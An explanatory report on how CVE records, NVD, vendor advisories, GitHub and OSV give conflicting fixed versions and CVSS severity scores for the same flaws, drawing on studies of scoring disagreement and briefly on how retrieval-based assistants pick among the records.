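# Conflicting vulnerability records: how NVD, vendor, GitHub and OSV advisories disagree, and how AI assistants choose among them

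## What are these records, and how does one flaw come to have several?

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can exploit to read data, alter it or stop the system from working. People who run the software need to know how serious the flaw is, which versions contain it and which version fixes it. Several organisations publish this information, and the main sources for defenders are the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the notices that software makers issue about their own products, the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV, a collection of records on open-source software. Nearly all of them label a flaw with the same public number, its CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, but the records under that number often give different facts.

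One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021 as CVE-2021-44228.

### The CVE record and the vendor advisory

The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort to catalogue flaws, relies on other organisations to write most of its records. It authorises these organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign identifiers within an agreed scope and to publish the first record under each one. Many CNAs are vendors. The Apache Software Foundation is the CNA for Log4j, as Mandl and Mandl (2026) note in *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem*, which traces how information about Log4Shell spread.

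A researcher usually reports the flaw to the vendor privately and allows a fixed period, often 90 days, for a fix, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study based on the full CVE catalogue. The CNA reserves an identifier when it accepts the report. It publishes the CVE record when the flaw becomes public, usually with the fix and an advisory.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body examines the report and, if it finds a real flaw, directs another CNA to assign the identifier. Someone other than the vendor may therefore write the CVE record. Researchers can also go to an independent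 issuer such as VulDB when a vendor is not a CNA or does not reply, and Mosk found that VulDB had issued 44% of the CVEs for Chinese firms.

A CNA has to put very little in the record. It must list at least one product as "affected" or "unknown", and it must give the type or cause of the flaw or say that it cannot yet tell. The rules recommend identifying fixed versions but don't require it. A CVE Program guide for people filling in the form lists the required elements as the identifier, the affected products, a description and references, with no severity score. A valid CVE record can therefore lack both a score and a fixed version, and whoever adds them later has to use their own judgement.

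The CNA that owns a record normally makes any changes to it. It should update the record after a material change, such as the release of a fix, though under the rules it may consider how much work the update would take and how old the record is. Anyone may dispute the content through a formal procedure. In urgent cases, a top-level supervising body can ask the programme's secretariat to intervene.

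The second record is the vendor advisory, a notice in which a product's maker or distributor lists the affected and fixed versions. It uses the vendor's own product names and often its own numbering. Mandl and Mandl count these advisories as primary sources because they often give precise details of workarounds, available fixes and backports (fixes that a maintainer applies to an older release line). The CVE Program forbids a CNA from contradicting, in its advisories, what it published in the corresponding CVE record, so the two should agree when one organisation writes both.

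That rule applies only to flaws for which the CNA assigned the identifier, and one identifier can cover many products. If several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, the CNA must give them a single CVE. Each vendor that ships the code may then write an advisory about a flaw whose CVE record belongs to another organization. Linux distributions do this routinely because they patch and backport on their own schedules, as Lowe and Gong (2025) explain in *Supporting the upstream field in OSV*. The impact of one upstream CVE, and the update that fixes it, can therefore differ considerably between distributions. Debian and the library's author can list different fixed versions and both be correct, because the versions belong to different packages.

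### What NVD adds

NIST, the US standards agency, runs NVD. NVD takes its records from the CVE List, the CVE Program's official catalogue, and NIST's analysts then add information to some of them, which NIST calls enrichment. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Status* page, enrichment adds a severity score on the CVSS scale of 0 to 10, a weakness type from a standard catalogue, tags on the reference links, and a CPE statement of which products the flaw affects.

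In the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a product-naming scheme, the vulnerable Log4j release 2.14.1 is `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1` followed by a row of wildcards. Java developers know it as the Maven package `org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core:2.14.1` (Maven is the main Java package system), and on disk it may be a file called `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar`. Mandl and Mandl use these three names to show that a tool must recognise them as one component before it can compare anything. The tool will overlook a real flaw if it misses a match and raise a false alarm if it makes a wrong one.

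The description and references on an NVD page come from the CNA, while the CPE list and NVD's own score come from NIST staff, who may assess the same flaw differently. Outsiders cannot edit either part, but they can email NIST to ask for a review.

The enrichment also arrives late. Mosk downloaded NVD's data twice and looked at flaws published since June 2026 in the products of thirteen large US technology firms. On 10 September, 71% of these flaws had a CPE entry; by 28 October, 93% did. NIST has strong reason to prioritize these firms' products, so the delay is probably longer for others.

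### GitHub's two kinds of advisory

GitHub, the platform that hosts most open-source code, runs its own database of reviewed and unreviewed advisories. According to GitHub, its staff check each *reviewed* advisory for validity, make sure it has a full description, and map it to a named package in a supported ecosystem such as npm, Maven or pip. GitHub imports *unreviewed* advisories automatically from the NVD feed, without checking them for validity or completeness. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning developers about vulnerable dependencies, sends alerts only for reviewed advisories. Both kinds have identifiers starting with GHSA.

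GitHub has not reviewed most of the advisories in its database. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, collected 288,604 advisories in August 2025 and found that GitHub had reviewed 23,563, about 8%. Many of the others concern software outside GitHub's supported ecosystems and may never be reviewed.

Most reviewed GitHub advisories begin either as an NVD entry or as a repository advisory, which a project's maintainers draft on GitHub, discuss in private and publish alongside their fix. GitHub's curators then review the repository advisory for the global database. The maintainers' version is close to a vendor advisory. GitHub is also a CNA, so a maintainer's draft can supply the CVE record, the GitHub advisory and the text on the NVD page. When that happens, agreement among the three pages is not independent confirmation.

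Once an advisory is public, anyone can propose a change to its severity, affected packages or description, and GitHub's curators decide whether to accept it. This openness sets GitHub apart from NVD and the CVE List. It also means a reviewed advisory can come to differ from the record it was based on, and be more or less accurate as a result.

### OSV, mostly a collector

OSV is both a format for open-source vulnerability records and the database at osv.dev that collects them. Records in this format identify software by ecosystem, package and version, as package managers do, or by commits in a Git repository. GitHub publishes its advisories in this format. OSV.dev's *Data sources* page lists GitHub's database as a source, along with those of the Python, Go and Rust communities and several Linux distributions. OSV.dev's staff convert feeds such as Debian's to the format.

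OSV.dev collects records from other databases and does not normally correct them. OSV.dev's *Frequently Asked Questions* direct anyone who finds an error to the database where the record originated. The service aims to be no more than 15 minutes behind its sources 99.5% of the time, so it passes on mistakes and corrections about equally fast. But if a source that supplies its records through Git or a web interface deletes one, OSV.dev keeps its copy live and marked as valid, even though the source no longer has the record.

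OSV.dev makes some decisions of its own. It expands version ranges into explicit lists of versions and maps commits to releases. Since August 2026 it has also done more processing of raw CVEs. *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data* (Lowe, 2026) describes a pipeline that reads the CVE List directly, combines each record with NVD's version, and prefers explicit fix commits and closed version ranges to open-ended ones. The merged record may differ from both sources, although it now stores the raw versions it came from. The pipeline covers only flaws with an identifiable open-source repository and resolvable versions. It does not guess package names, which OSV.dev leaves to GitHub and the language communities.

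One flaw can therefore have several entries inside OSV alone, and three fields connect them. An *alias* is another identifier for the same vulnerability, and the two records have no functional difference except the identifier. *Upstream* links, for example, a Debian notice to the CVE it addresses. *Related* links distinct flaws that share a root cause or an impact. OSV.dev repeatedly recomputes aliases in batches, and curators of Go's vulnerability database note in *data/reports* that it sometimes treats two identifiers as aliases when they would call them only related. A program that relies on such a link can wrongly apply one flaw's fixed version to another.

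| Record | Who writes it | Who may change it | How it names software | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | The CNA, often the vendor | The CNA; others may dispute it | Vendor and product names, versions | Description, affected products, type of flaw, references; sometimes a score and fixed versions |
| Vendor advisory | The product's maker or distributor | The same organisation | Its own product and package names | Affected and fixed versions, backports, workarounds |
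| NVD entry | The CNA for the base text, NIST for the enrichment | NIST, on its own initiative or on request | CPE | Score, weakness type, product list, tagged references |
| GitHub advisory, reviewed | Maintainers or another database, then GitHub's curators | The curators; anyone may propose an edit | Ecosystem and package | Severity, affected and patched versions, description |
| GitHub advisory, unreviewed | An automatic import from NVD | As above | No checked package mapping | Whatever the NVD feed supplied |
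| OSV record | The source database, or OSV.dev's conversion | The source; OSV.dev for its conversions | Ecosystem and package, or Git commits | Affected ranges, version lists, aliases, upstream links |

### How much of this is copying?

Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, counted 215,566 GitHub advisories on 2 November 2023 and found that 214,092 of them, or 99.3%, referenced NVD. This often-quoted figure makes GitHub's database look like little more than a copy of NVD.

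The 99.3% mostly reflects GitHub's automatic import from NVD, which supplied the 201,687 GitHub advisories that were unreviewed in the same month. A reviewed advisory can link to NVD and still give a different severity or fixed version, because a curator looked again.

The routes have also shifted since then. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by much the same team, reports that 44.3% of reviewed advisories from July 2022 to August 2025 were based on a repository advisory, compared with 80.1% in a more recent group. Partly because of this change, the mean wait for a review fell from about 35 days to about 19. So for new flaws in open-source packages, GitHub's reviewed record is now based mainly on what maintainers wrote.

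Where other databases do depend on NVD, a flaw missing from NVD is missing from them too. Ayala and colleagues followed CVE-2021-3902, a critical flaw in dompdf, a PHP library that turns web pages into PDF files. Its record in the CVE List was still marked "reserved" and had no details, so NVD had no entry. A search of GitHub's database also found nothing, so no alerts went out. Of 100 popular projects that used the library, 61 allowed a vulnerable version. The researchers found 47 such CVEs missing from NVD. MITRE, the CVE Program's secretariat, attributed most of the gaps to CNAs that had not yet published their records.

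OSV in turn takes in GitHub's advisories. Dependency-Track's *about vulnerability data sources*, a manual page for a tool that checks software inventories, warns that the two therefore cover much of the same ground. When both list the same fixed version, the information often comes from a single source. For a second opinion, readers can look to whoever assessed the flaw afresh, which may be the CNA, a distributor that tested its own packages, NIST's analysts or GitHub's curators.

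### Scale, and NIST's retreat in April 2026

The CVE List held 397,187 published records on 28 October 2026, by Mosk's count, and more than two fifths of them date from January 2024 or later. The GitHub database covered about 67% of those recent CVEs and OSV about 42%, so many flaws have no open-source record to compare with NVD's. GitHub had 35,774 reviewed advisories on 23 September 2026. Segal and colleagues report that 10,492 of these date from 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025, and that no single project explains the jump, since the largest contributor accounts for 629.

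NIST could not keep pace with new CVEs. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but did not clear a backlog that had been building since early 2024. The security company VulnCheck estimated that NIST had enriched only about 14,000, or 32%, of the CVEs with 2025 identifiers (The Hacker News, 2026). The two figures are compatible if much of NIST's work in 2025 was on CVEs with older identifiers.

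On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now prioritizes CVEs that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, CVEs in software that the federal government uses, and CVEs in "critical software" as a presidential order defines it, which includes programs that run with elevated privileges. Every other CVE still gets an NVD page, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same status to its backlog of CVEs from before 1 March 2026, except those on CISA's list, which it had always prioritized.

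For these unscheduled flaws, the problem is missing data more than conflicting data. The page shows what the CNA supplied, so if the CNA gave no score or usable version range, the page has none. A missing product list can mislead, because a scanner that searches by CPE finds no match, and a hurried reader may take that to mean "not affected".

NIST used to score every submitted CVE, even when the CNA had already done so. It no longer does this routinely, though users can request a separate score. New NVD pages should therefore show fewer pairs of conflicting scores, but that doesn't mean the scores are better. A CNA that underrates its own product now faces less of a check. Conflicting scores from earlier years remain online.

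The third change concerns records that a CNA edits after NIST has enriched them. NIST used to re-analyse all of these, but now does so only when it is aware of a modification that materially affects the enrichment. Suppose a CNA first gives 2.4.1 as the fixed version, NIST builds its CPE range on that, and the CNA later finds the fix incomplete and changes the record to 2.4.2. The edit is material, but NIST has to notice it. Until then, the NVD page can show the new description with the old range. Such pages have the status "Modified After Enrichment", which NVD says means that the data may need amendment and that staff do not routinely review it. The new policy is therefore likely to produce disagreement between NVD and the CVE record, and within a single NVD page.

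Databases that draw on NVD have begun to bypass it. OSV.dev long relied on NVD for product names and repository links but has begun reading the CVE List directly, a change Lowe attributes to NVD's slowdowns. This removes a delay but makes OSV's CVE records depend more on how well each CNA fills in the form. GitHub's unreviewed advisories still come from the NVD feed, so they lack any information missing from it.

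### What happens when an assistant reads them

A retrieval-augmented assistant combines a language model with a retriever, a separate component that scores the documents in a collection against the user's question and passes the highest-scoring few to the model. The model then answers from those documents and from what it learned in training. If a user asks which version fixes CVE-2021-44228, the retriever might return the NVD page, the Apache notice, a GitHub advisory, a Linux distribution's bulletin or some mixture of them, but the user typically sees one version number in the answer.

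If that number is too low, a team installs an update that does not fix the flaw and closes the ticket. If it is too high, or belongs to another distribution's package, the team looks for a release it does not need or cannot install. A wrong severity score affects which flaws get fixed first. Few organisations can patch everything at once, and only about 1% of the CVEs in Mosk's data were exploited within two or three months of publication, so organisations prioritise, commonly by score. A flaw scored too low waits while attackers may already be using it, and one scored too high takes time that another flaw needed. Errors that falsely reassure are worse, because a team that believes it has patched a flaw has little reason to check again.

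## How often do the sources disagree about severity, and why?

When NVD and a CNA both score the same CVE, their scores differ about three times in five, according to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), which compared NVD with every CNA that publishes scores. Many of the differences are small, but others move a flaw into a different severity band and so change its patching priority.

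### How eight ratings become a score

Someone who scores a flaw under version 3.1 of CVSS rates it on eight points. The ratings, written as a row of abbreviations, form the CVSS vector, and a fixed formula turns the vector into a number from 0 to 10. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list the possible ratings and the number behind each:

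| Rating | What the scorer has to decide | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent network 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack works at will or needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if scope is Changed, Low 0.68 and High 0.5) |
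| User interaction (UI) | Whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the attack can cross a security boundary and harm other components | Unchanged or Changed (no number, but it selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The formula has one part for the harm an attack does and another for how easy the attack is:

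```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
Impact         = 6.42 × ISS                                      if scope is Unchanged
               = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15   if scope is Changed
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Score          = Impact + Exploitability                         if scope is Unchanged
               = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)                if scope is Changed
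```

The formula caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

The four exploitability values are multiplied together, so the effect of one rating depends on the others. Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without an account or a victim's help, causing total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability with no change of scope. The flaw scores 9.8 if attack complexity is Low and 8.1 if it is High. If the attacker needs local access instead, changing complexity from Low to High lowers the score by less.

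The constants look arbitrary, and the CVSS standard does not explain them. The experts who maintain the standard sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into severity levels and hired mathematicians to find an equation that fitted those levels. Mell and colleagues later asked twelve of the maintainers to rank 66 vectors, which together cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in NVD. They then looked for the scoring system closest to CVSS that was fully consistent with the pooled ranking. The official scores differed from it by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula therefore matches the maintainers' opinions fairly well, though the test could not show whether those opinions match the harm vulnerabilities do in practice. Since every scorer uses the same formula, large gaps between scores must come from the ratings.

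### One flaw, four published vectors

CVE-2019-5736 is a flaw in runC, a program that starts containers (isolated environments for running software). An attacker inside a container can overwrite runC on the host machine and take over the host. NVD, Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical (which makes Ubuntu) each published a vector for it. Zhang and colleagues also asked two analysts at a CNA, who had carried out the attack on Ubuntu 22.04, to rate the flaw from experience.

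All five vectors have a local attack vector, required user interaction, changed scope and High for each of the three impacts. With those impacts, ISS is 0.915 and the impact part comes to 6.05. Only attack complexity and privileges differ:

| Scorer | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 1.83 | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 1.05 | 7.7 |
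| SUSE | High | Low | 0.84 | 7.5 |
| The analysts | Low | High | 1.08 | 7.7 |

For NVD's vector, the formula gives 1.08 × (6.05 + 1.83) = 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6. SUSE labelled its vector CVSS 3.0, but the scores are comparable because versions 3.0 and 3.1 use the same formula.

Red Hat and the analysts both gave the vulnerability a severity score of 7.7, so comparing only the scores would hide their disagreement on two of the underlying ratings. Red Hat rated the attack as hard to carry out but open to anyone, while the analysts rated it as easy for someone who already has root, the highest privilege, inside the container.

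The analysts rated the required privileges as High because their attack needed root in the container, but no published vector uses that rating. The standard also leaves room for a rating of None. A scorer could defend it by imagining an attacker who tricks a victim into starting a malicious container, since that attacker needs no account on the host.

All five scores are High, so a company that sorts flaws by band would treat them alike. But for CVE-2023-7063, NVD and Wordfence, a CNA for WordPress plugins, disagreed about one rating, user interaction, and that put the flaw in two different bands. The same rating can also change the band of one of the four most common vectors in NVD. That vector describes a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges but does need a victim's action, changes scope, and causes some loss of confidentiality and integrity. It scores 6.1 (Medium),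 but 7.2 (High) if the scorer decides that the victim need not do anything.

### How often NVD and the CNAs differ

Zhang and colleagues collected all CVEs with a CVSS 3.1 vector up to January 2025 and found 44,180 that both NVD and a CNA had scored. They could use 43,997 of these in their statistical models, and the two sources had published different scores for 26,931 of them, or 61%.

For each CNA, the study also calculated the median number of the eight ratings that differed from NVD's, across the CVEs that both had scored. The median was at least one for 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), which means that each of these CNAs disagreed with NVD on at least one rating in at least half of their shared CVEs.

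This count probably overstates the disagreement. NVD's analysts told the researchers that if NVD marks a CVE as analysed without adding its own score, readers can assume it accepts the CNA's score. If analysts add a second score mainly when they disagree, conflicts will be unusually common among CVEs with two scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a second count, the "Consumer-View", which adds 27,942 CVEs that only the CNA had scored and treats them all as agreement. In that count, 139 of 288 CNAs (48%) had a median of at least one. The second count understates disagreement, since it treats NVD as agreeing about flaws its staff may never have assessed. The true share probably lies between the two.

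Disagreement with NVD varies widely among CNAs. Oracle and NVD differed on only five individual ratings across 335 CVEs. VulDB had a median of three differing ratings per CVE, the highest among the twenty largest CNAs, and disagreed with NVD about confidentiality in 3,896 of 4,742 CVEs.

Each organisation also tends to disagree with NVD about particular ratings. Wordfence and NVD differed on user interaction in 45% of their shared CVEs and on no other rating in more than about 13%. Intel differed from NVD most often on attack complexity (50%), and Samsung's mobile division on privileges (52%). This pattern suggests that each organisation has its own consistent way of judging a particular rating, because careless scoring would spread errors more evenly.

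Researchers had found similar conflicts before CNAs became so numerous. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared the severity rankings of 1,329 Firefox CVEs in three sources: the project's bug tracker, Mozilla's security advisories, and NVD. The rankings correlated only weakly. All three sources gave the same rank to two of ten flaws fixed in Firefox 77. Mozilla put another two in its top group that NVD put in its bottom group, although security specialists had assessed them in both places. Some of the mismatch comes from converting the sources' different scales to a common one. Even so, a developer would have fixed those two flaws first or last depending on whether they followed Mozilla's order or NVD's.

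### GitHub and NVD

GitHub has more scored CVEs in common with NVD than any other CNA in the comparison. Across the 5,441 CVEs that both had scored up to January 2025, they differed on availability in 24%, on scope and attack complexity in 23% each, and on attack vector in only 4%. Across all eight metrics, 81% of the individual ratings matched.

NVD runs its own comparison, described in *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*. NVD takes the latest 40 CVEs for which a CNA supplied or updated a vector and compares the 320 ratings in those vectors with its own staff's ratings. A CNA is a "Contributor" if at least 70% of its ratings match and a "Provider" if at least 95% do. GitHub matched on 262 ratings, or 82%, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026).

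That sounds like close agreement, but a vector has eight places to differ and one is enough to change the score. Only 3 of the 40 vectors matched in full. Running the 40 pairs through the formula gives these results:

| Result for the 40 CVEs | Number |
|---|---|
| Same vector | 3 |
| Different vectors, same score | 1 |
| NVD's score higher | 27 |
| GitHub's score higher | 9 |
| Scores in different severity bands | 21 |

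GitHub and NVD put more than half of the sampled flaws in different severity bands, even though they agree on 82% of the individual ratings in their vectors. The widest gap is for CVE-2026-48776, which scores 4.2 (Medium) with GitHub's vector and 9.1 (Critical) with NVD's. The two vectors for CVE-2026-54299 differ on three ratings, but both give a score of 7.5. The sample is small, and it isn't random because it consists of GitHub's most recent CVEs with scores from both sources.

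The sources disagree most often about attack complexity. In 19 of the 40 CVEs, it is High in GitHub's vector and Low in NVD's, and the reverse never occurs. Each time, NVD's stated reason is that its analyst found no sign of a race condition (an attack that depends on exact timing), of secrets specific to one installation, or of a need to intercept traffic. In CVE-2026-43994, this is the only difference between the two vectors, and it raises the score from GitHub's 8.1 to NVD's 9.8.

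The stated reasons show how NVD's staff deal with gaps in the public text. If the text mentions no obstacle to the attack, they rate attack complexity as Low, though a maintainer who knows the code may have good grounds for High and not have written them down. If the text mentions no limit on the damage to integrity, they rate that damage as High. They treat scope the opposite way, choosing the milder "Unchanged" in seven of the ten disputes over it because nobody had identified a boundary that the attack crosses.

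RogoLabs' *The Consensus Engine*, a public tracker, compares NVD's scores with those in the whole GitHub Advisory Database, including advisories on CVEs assigned by CNAs other than GitHub. It also reports that when a CVE has both scores, they differ more often than they agree. RogoLabs' *Methodology* describes several limits on this result. Only about 4.5% of the CVEs in the data have a score from both databases, and these mostly concern software packages, so the result does not apply to hardware or network equipment. In about 7% of the conflicts, NVD's staff did not assess the flaw, and the score on NVD's page is the CNA's. In another 8%, the scores differ by exactly 0.1, which can happen when two calculators round the same vector differently. GitHub may also have copied its score from the CNA, in which case the real disagreement is between the CNA and NVD.

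### Who scores higher, and does it matter who goes first?

A vendor might want to play down flaws in its own products. Zhang and colleagues tested for such tendencies with two statistical models. The first estimates what makes a disagreement more likely. The second uses only the CVEs whose scores differ, and estimates the size and direction of the gap.

In the second model, being a vendor raises a CNA's score relative to NVD's by 1.2 points. Being a CERT, an emergency response team for security incidents, also raises it by 1.2 points, while being a research organisation lowers it by 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors and CERTs usually score flaws higher than NVD does, and that researchers usually score them lower.

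The model supports a weaker conclusion about vendors. Its figures are differences from other CNAs, and its baseline is minus 1.5, so a CNA outside the listed types would score well below NVD. Adding 1.2 for a vendor still leaves it about a quarter of a point below NVD for a description of ordinary length. Vendors therefore score higher than researchers, but the model does not show that they score higher than NVD. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier study, which looked closely at only ten CNAs, for concluding that NVD generally gives the higher score. Their own coefficients fit that conclusion better than Zhang and colleagues suggest, and the 40 GitHub CVEs fit it too.

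These results give little evidence that vendors as a group understate the severity of their flaws more than other CNAs do, though individual vendors might. The model explains only about 12% of the variation in the size of the gap, so the type of organisation that scored a flaw is a poor predictor of the gap for any single CVE.

*A Comparative Analysis of NVD, JVNDB and CNVD* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that China's national database, CNVD, gave a higher severity score than NVD in 63% of 87,423 shared entries, by 1.5 to 2 points on average. CNVD's staff more often rated attacks as simple and as possible without logging in. Japan's database, JVNDB, mostly followed NVD. The comparison with CNVD used CVSS 2.0, an older version with a different formula, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to version 3.1, but it is another case of one organisation regularly scoring higher than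 another.

The order of scoring also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of disagreement (the chance that two vectors differ divided by the chance that they match) were about eight times higher when the CNA scored first, before adjusting for the type of CNA. After adjustment, the odds were about 2.7 times higher for vendors and 1.2 times higher for researchers. The increase was much larger than eightfold for bug bounty platforms, which pay people to report flaws, but the data include only four such CNAs.

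Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two sides have different information at different times. They also think NVD may be more inclined to follow a vendor's assessment that is already public. Some of the eightfold difference could also come from how scores reach the database, though they did not measure this effect. If a CNA scores a flaw first and NVD's analyst agrees, the analyst may not add a second score, so the CVE never enters the comparison. If NVD scores first, the CNA can still publish a matching score later, and the CVE counts as agreement.

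### Why scorers reach different answers

A CNA's own scores can be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of CVEs that one CNA had described in identical words. Microsoft had 291 such groups, and in 207 of them at least two CVEs had different vectors. NVD's staff scored the same groups a little more consistently, with differences in 160.

Much of this inconsistency arises because some CNAs write descriptions from templates, so the same description can cover different kinds of flaw. CVE-2024-28907 and CVE-2024-30007, for example, share a description, but one involves how a program follows file links and the other how it manages privileges. When groups also had to share a weakness type, vendor and product, Microsoft's inconsistent groups fell from 207 to 75. That left Microsoft inconsistent in 75 of 159 groups, and NVD's staff in 62 of the same 159. Cisco was much more consistent,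 with inconsistent vectors in 4 of 41 groups, compared with 9 for NVD.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *The Flaw Within* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), found this problem throughout NVD. It used language-processing software to group 124,034 entries by the meaning of their descriptions. About 10% had ratings or descriptions inconsistent with those of similar entries. For example, three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product had identical descriptions but scores ranging from Medium to Critical.

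Zhang, Massacci and Zhang studied why NVD and the CNAs disagree by asking NVD, six CNAs and then seven more experts from the group that maintains CVSS about examples. From the replies they identified eight causes, several of which can apply to one CVE.

The most common complaint was about missing information. CVE descriptions often leave out details needed for scoring, such as the access an attacker must have. The CNA may also have information that NVD's staff cannot see, including working attack code. When CNAs explain their ratings in the questions and answers attached to an advisory, they tend to cover only the unusual ones, so they may explain why attack complexity is High but rarely why it is Low. NVD's analysts said they may have to assume the worst case when key facts are missing, which fits the reasons they gave for GitHub's CVEs.

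In other cases the scorers are assessing different things. A Linux distribution scores the flaw as it exists in its own product, and some distributions enable protections by default, such as SELinux, which restricts what each program may do. These protections can make the attack harder than it is in the original software. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, runC, Canonical's Low rating for attack complexity agrees with the analysts who tested on Canonical's own system, while Red Hat and SUSE may have had good reason to choose High for theirs. Both scores can be right for their own users, and averaging them would give a score that is wrong for both groups.

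One CVE can also cover more than one attack. CVE-2024-20509 has a route that depends on a race condition, which makes attack complexity High, and an easier route that only disrupts the service. A CNA told the researchers that it scores the route with the worst impact. Other scorers combine the worst features of each route, even if no single attack has all of them. Differences in weakness type and product, as in the pairs with identical descriptions, also cause disagreement in this group. The weakness type can differ between databases too, because NVD uses a shortened list of types and a CNA can choose from the full one.

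The remaining two causes are ambiguity in the CVSS standard and error. The standard's maintainers held several meetings on what counts as user interaction, partly because of cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code in the victim's browser. Version 4 of CVSS divides attack complexity into two ratings. Errors occur when a CNA submits wrong or incomplete data to the CVE system, and NVD's staff then score a flaw that differs from the one in the vendor's advisory. Zhang and colleagues give CVE-2021-1471 and CVE-2022-20955 as examples.

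The researchers assigned these causes to twelve CVEs. Poor descriptions and unequal access to information each apply to five, and no other cause applies to more than two. They chose the twelve as illustrations, so the tally doesn't measure how common each cause is across all CVEs. The replies also come from people explaining their own scores, who may find it easier to blame a poor description than to admit a mistake.

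The runC case gives some independent evidence that descriptions matter. Red Hat and SUSE used the same description and both rated attack complexity High. NVD and Canonical shared a different, slightly fuller description and both rated it Low. The wording may have led each pair to its rating, although scorers who read the same text may also have seen each other's ratings. Scorers can also agree without a good description. For Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a Linux kernel flaw, NVD, SUSE and CISA published identical vectors. The analysts who had carried out the attack chose the same vector, but they thought the description said too little about attack complexity.

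Organisations' scoring habits are regular enough that a model trained on one organisation's scores learns them along with whatever it learns about severity. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that predicts the eight ratings from a vulnerability's description, and tested it separately on each CNA's scores. Its accuracy fell for several CNAs, and for Wordfence's ratings of user interaction it was about 40% below the originally reported level.

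### Has agreement improved since 2025?

Zhang and colleagues repeated their Consumer-View count for February 2025 to March 2026. The share of CNAs with a median of at least one differing rating had dropped from 48% to 16% (27 of 174). They suggest that better descriptions may be the reason. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%, and one CNA told them it had begun to write more detailed ones.

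Longer descriptions probably reduce disagreement a little, but the researchers' own results suggest they are unlikely to explain a fall that large. In the first statistical model, each extra word reduces the odds of disagreement by about 0.2%, so twenty more words would reduce them by about 4%. Among descriptions of 10 to 30 words, identical descriptions received different vectors more often after 2025 than before. However, length is a crude measure of quality, and a few well-chosen words about privileges may reduce disagreement more than a long list of affected models.

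The way the measure works may be another reason. The Consumer-View counts a CVE that only the CNA has scored as agreement, so the measure falls when NVD scores fewer CVEs, even if NVD and the CNAs disagree just as often on the CVEs that both score. For a CNA to have a median of one, NVD must both score and dispute at least half of its CVEs. If the two disagree on 61% of the CVEs that both score, the average in the earlier data, NVD would have to score about 82% of that CNA's CVEs for the median to reach one. Below that level, the measure shows the CNA as agreeing with NVD.

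NVD's coverage in 2025 was far lower than that. The software company Sonatype found that 64% of that year's open-source CVEs had no CVSS score in NVD, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when vulnerability scores fall apart?*. VulnCheck's estimate that NIST had enriched about a third of the CVEs with 2025 identifiers also suggests low coverage. Zhang and colleagues do not make this argument; it is an inference from their definition. They acknowledge that the Consumer-View may overestimate agreement, but they use only that view for the later period. A count limited to CVEs that both sides scored after January 2025 would separate the two explanations. Their data end just before NIST stopped routinely rescoring CVEs in April 2026, so measured disagreement is likely to fall further even if scoring becomes no more consistent.

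Some of the improvement may be real. NVD emails CNAs the results of its comparisons and invites them to clarify their records or adjust their ratings, which gives CNAs a reason to move closer to NVD's view. Samsung's mobile division went from a median of two differing ratings to one. VulDB stayed at three, so NVD was still scoring at least half of VulDB's CVEs and disagreeing with its ratings.

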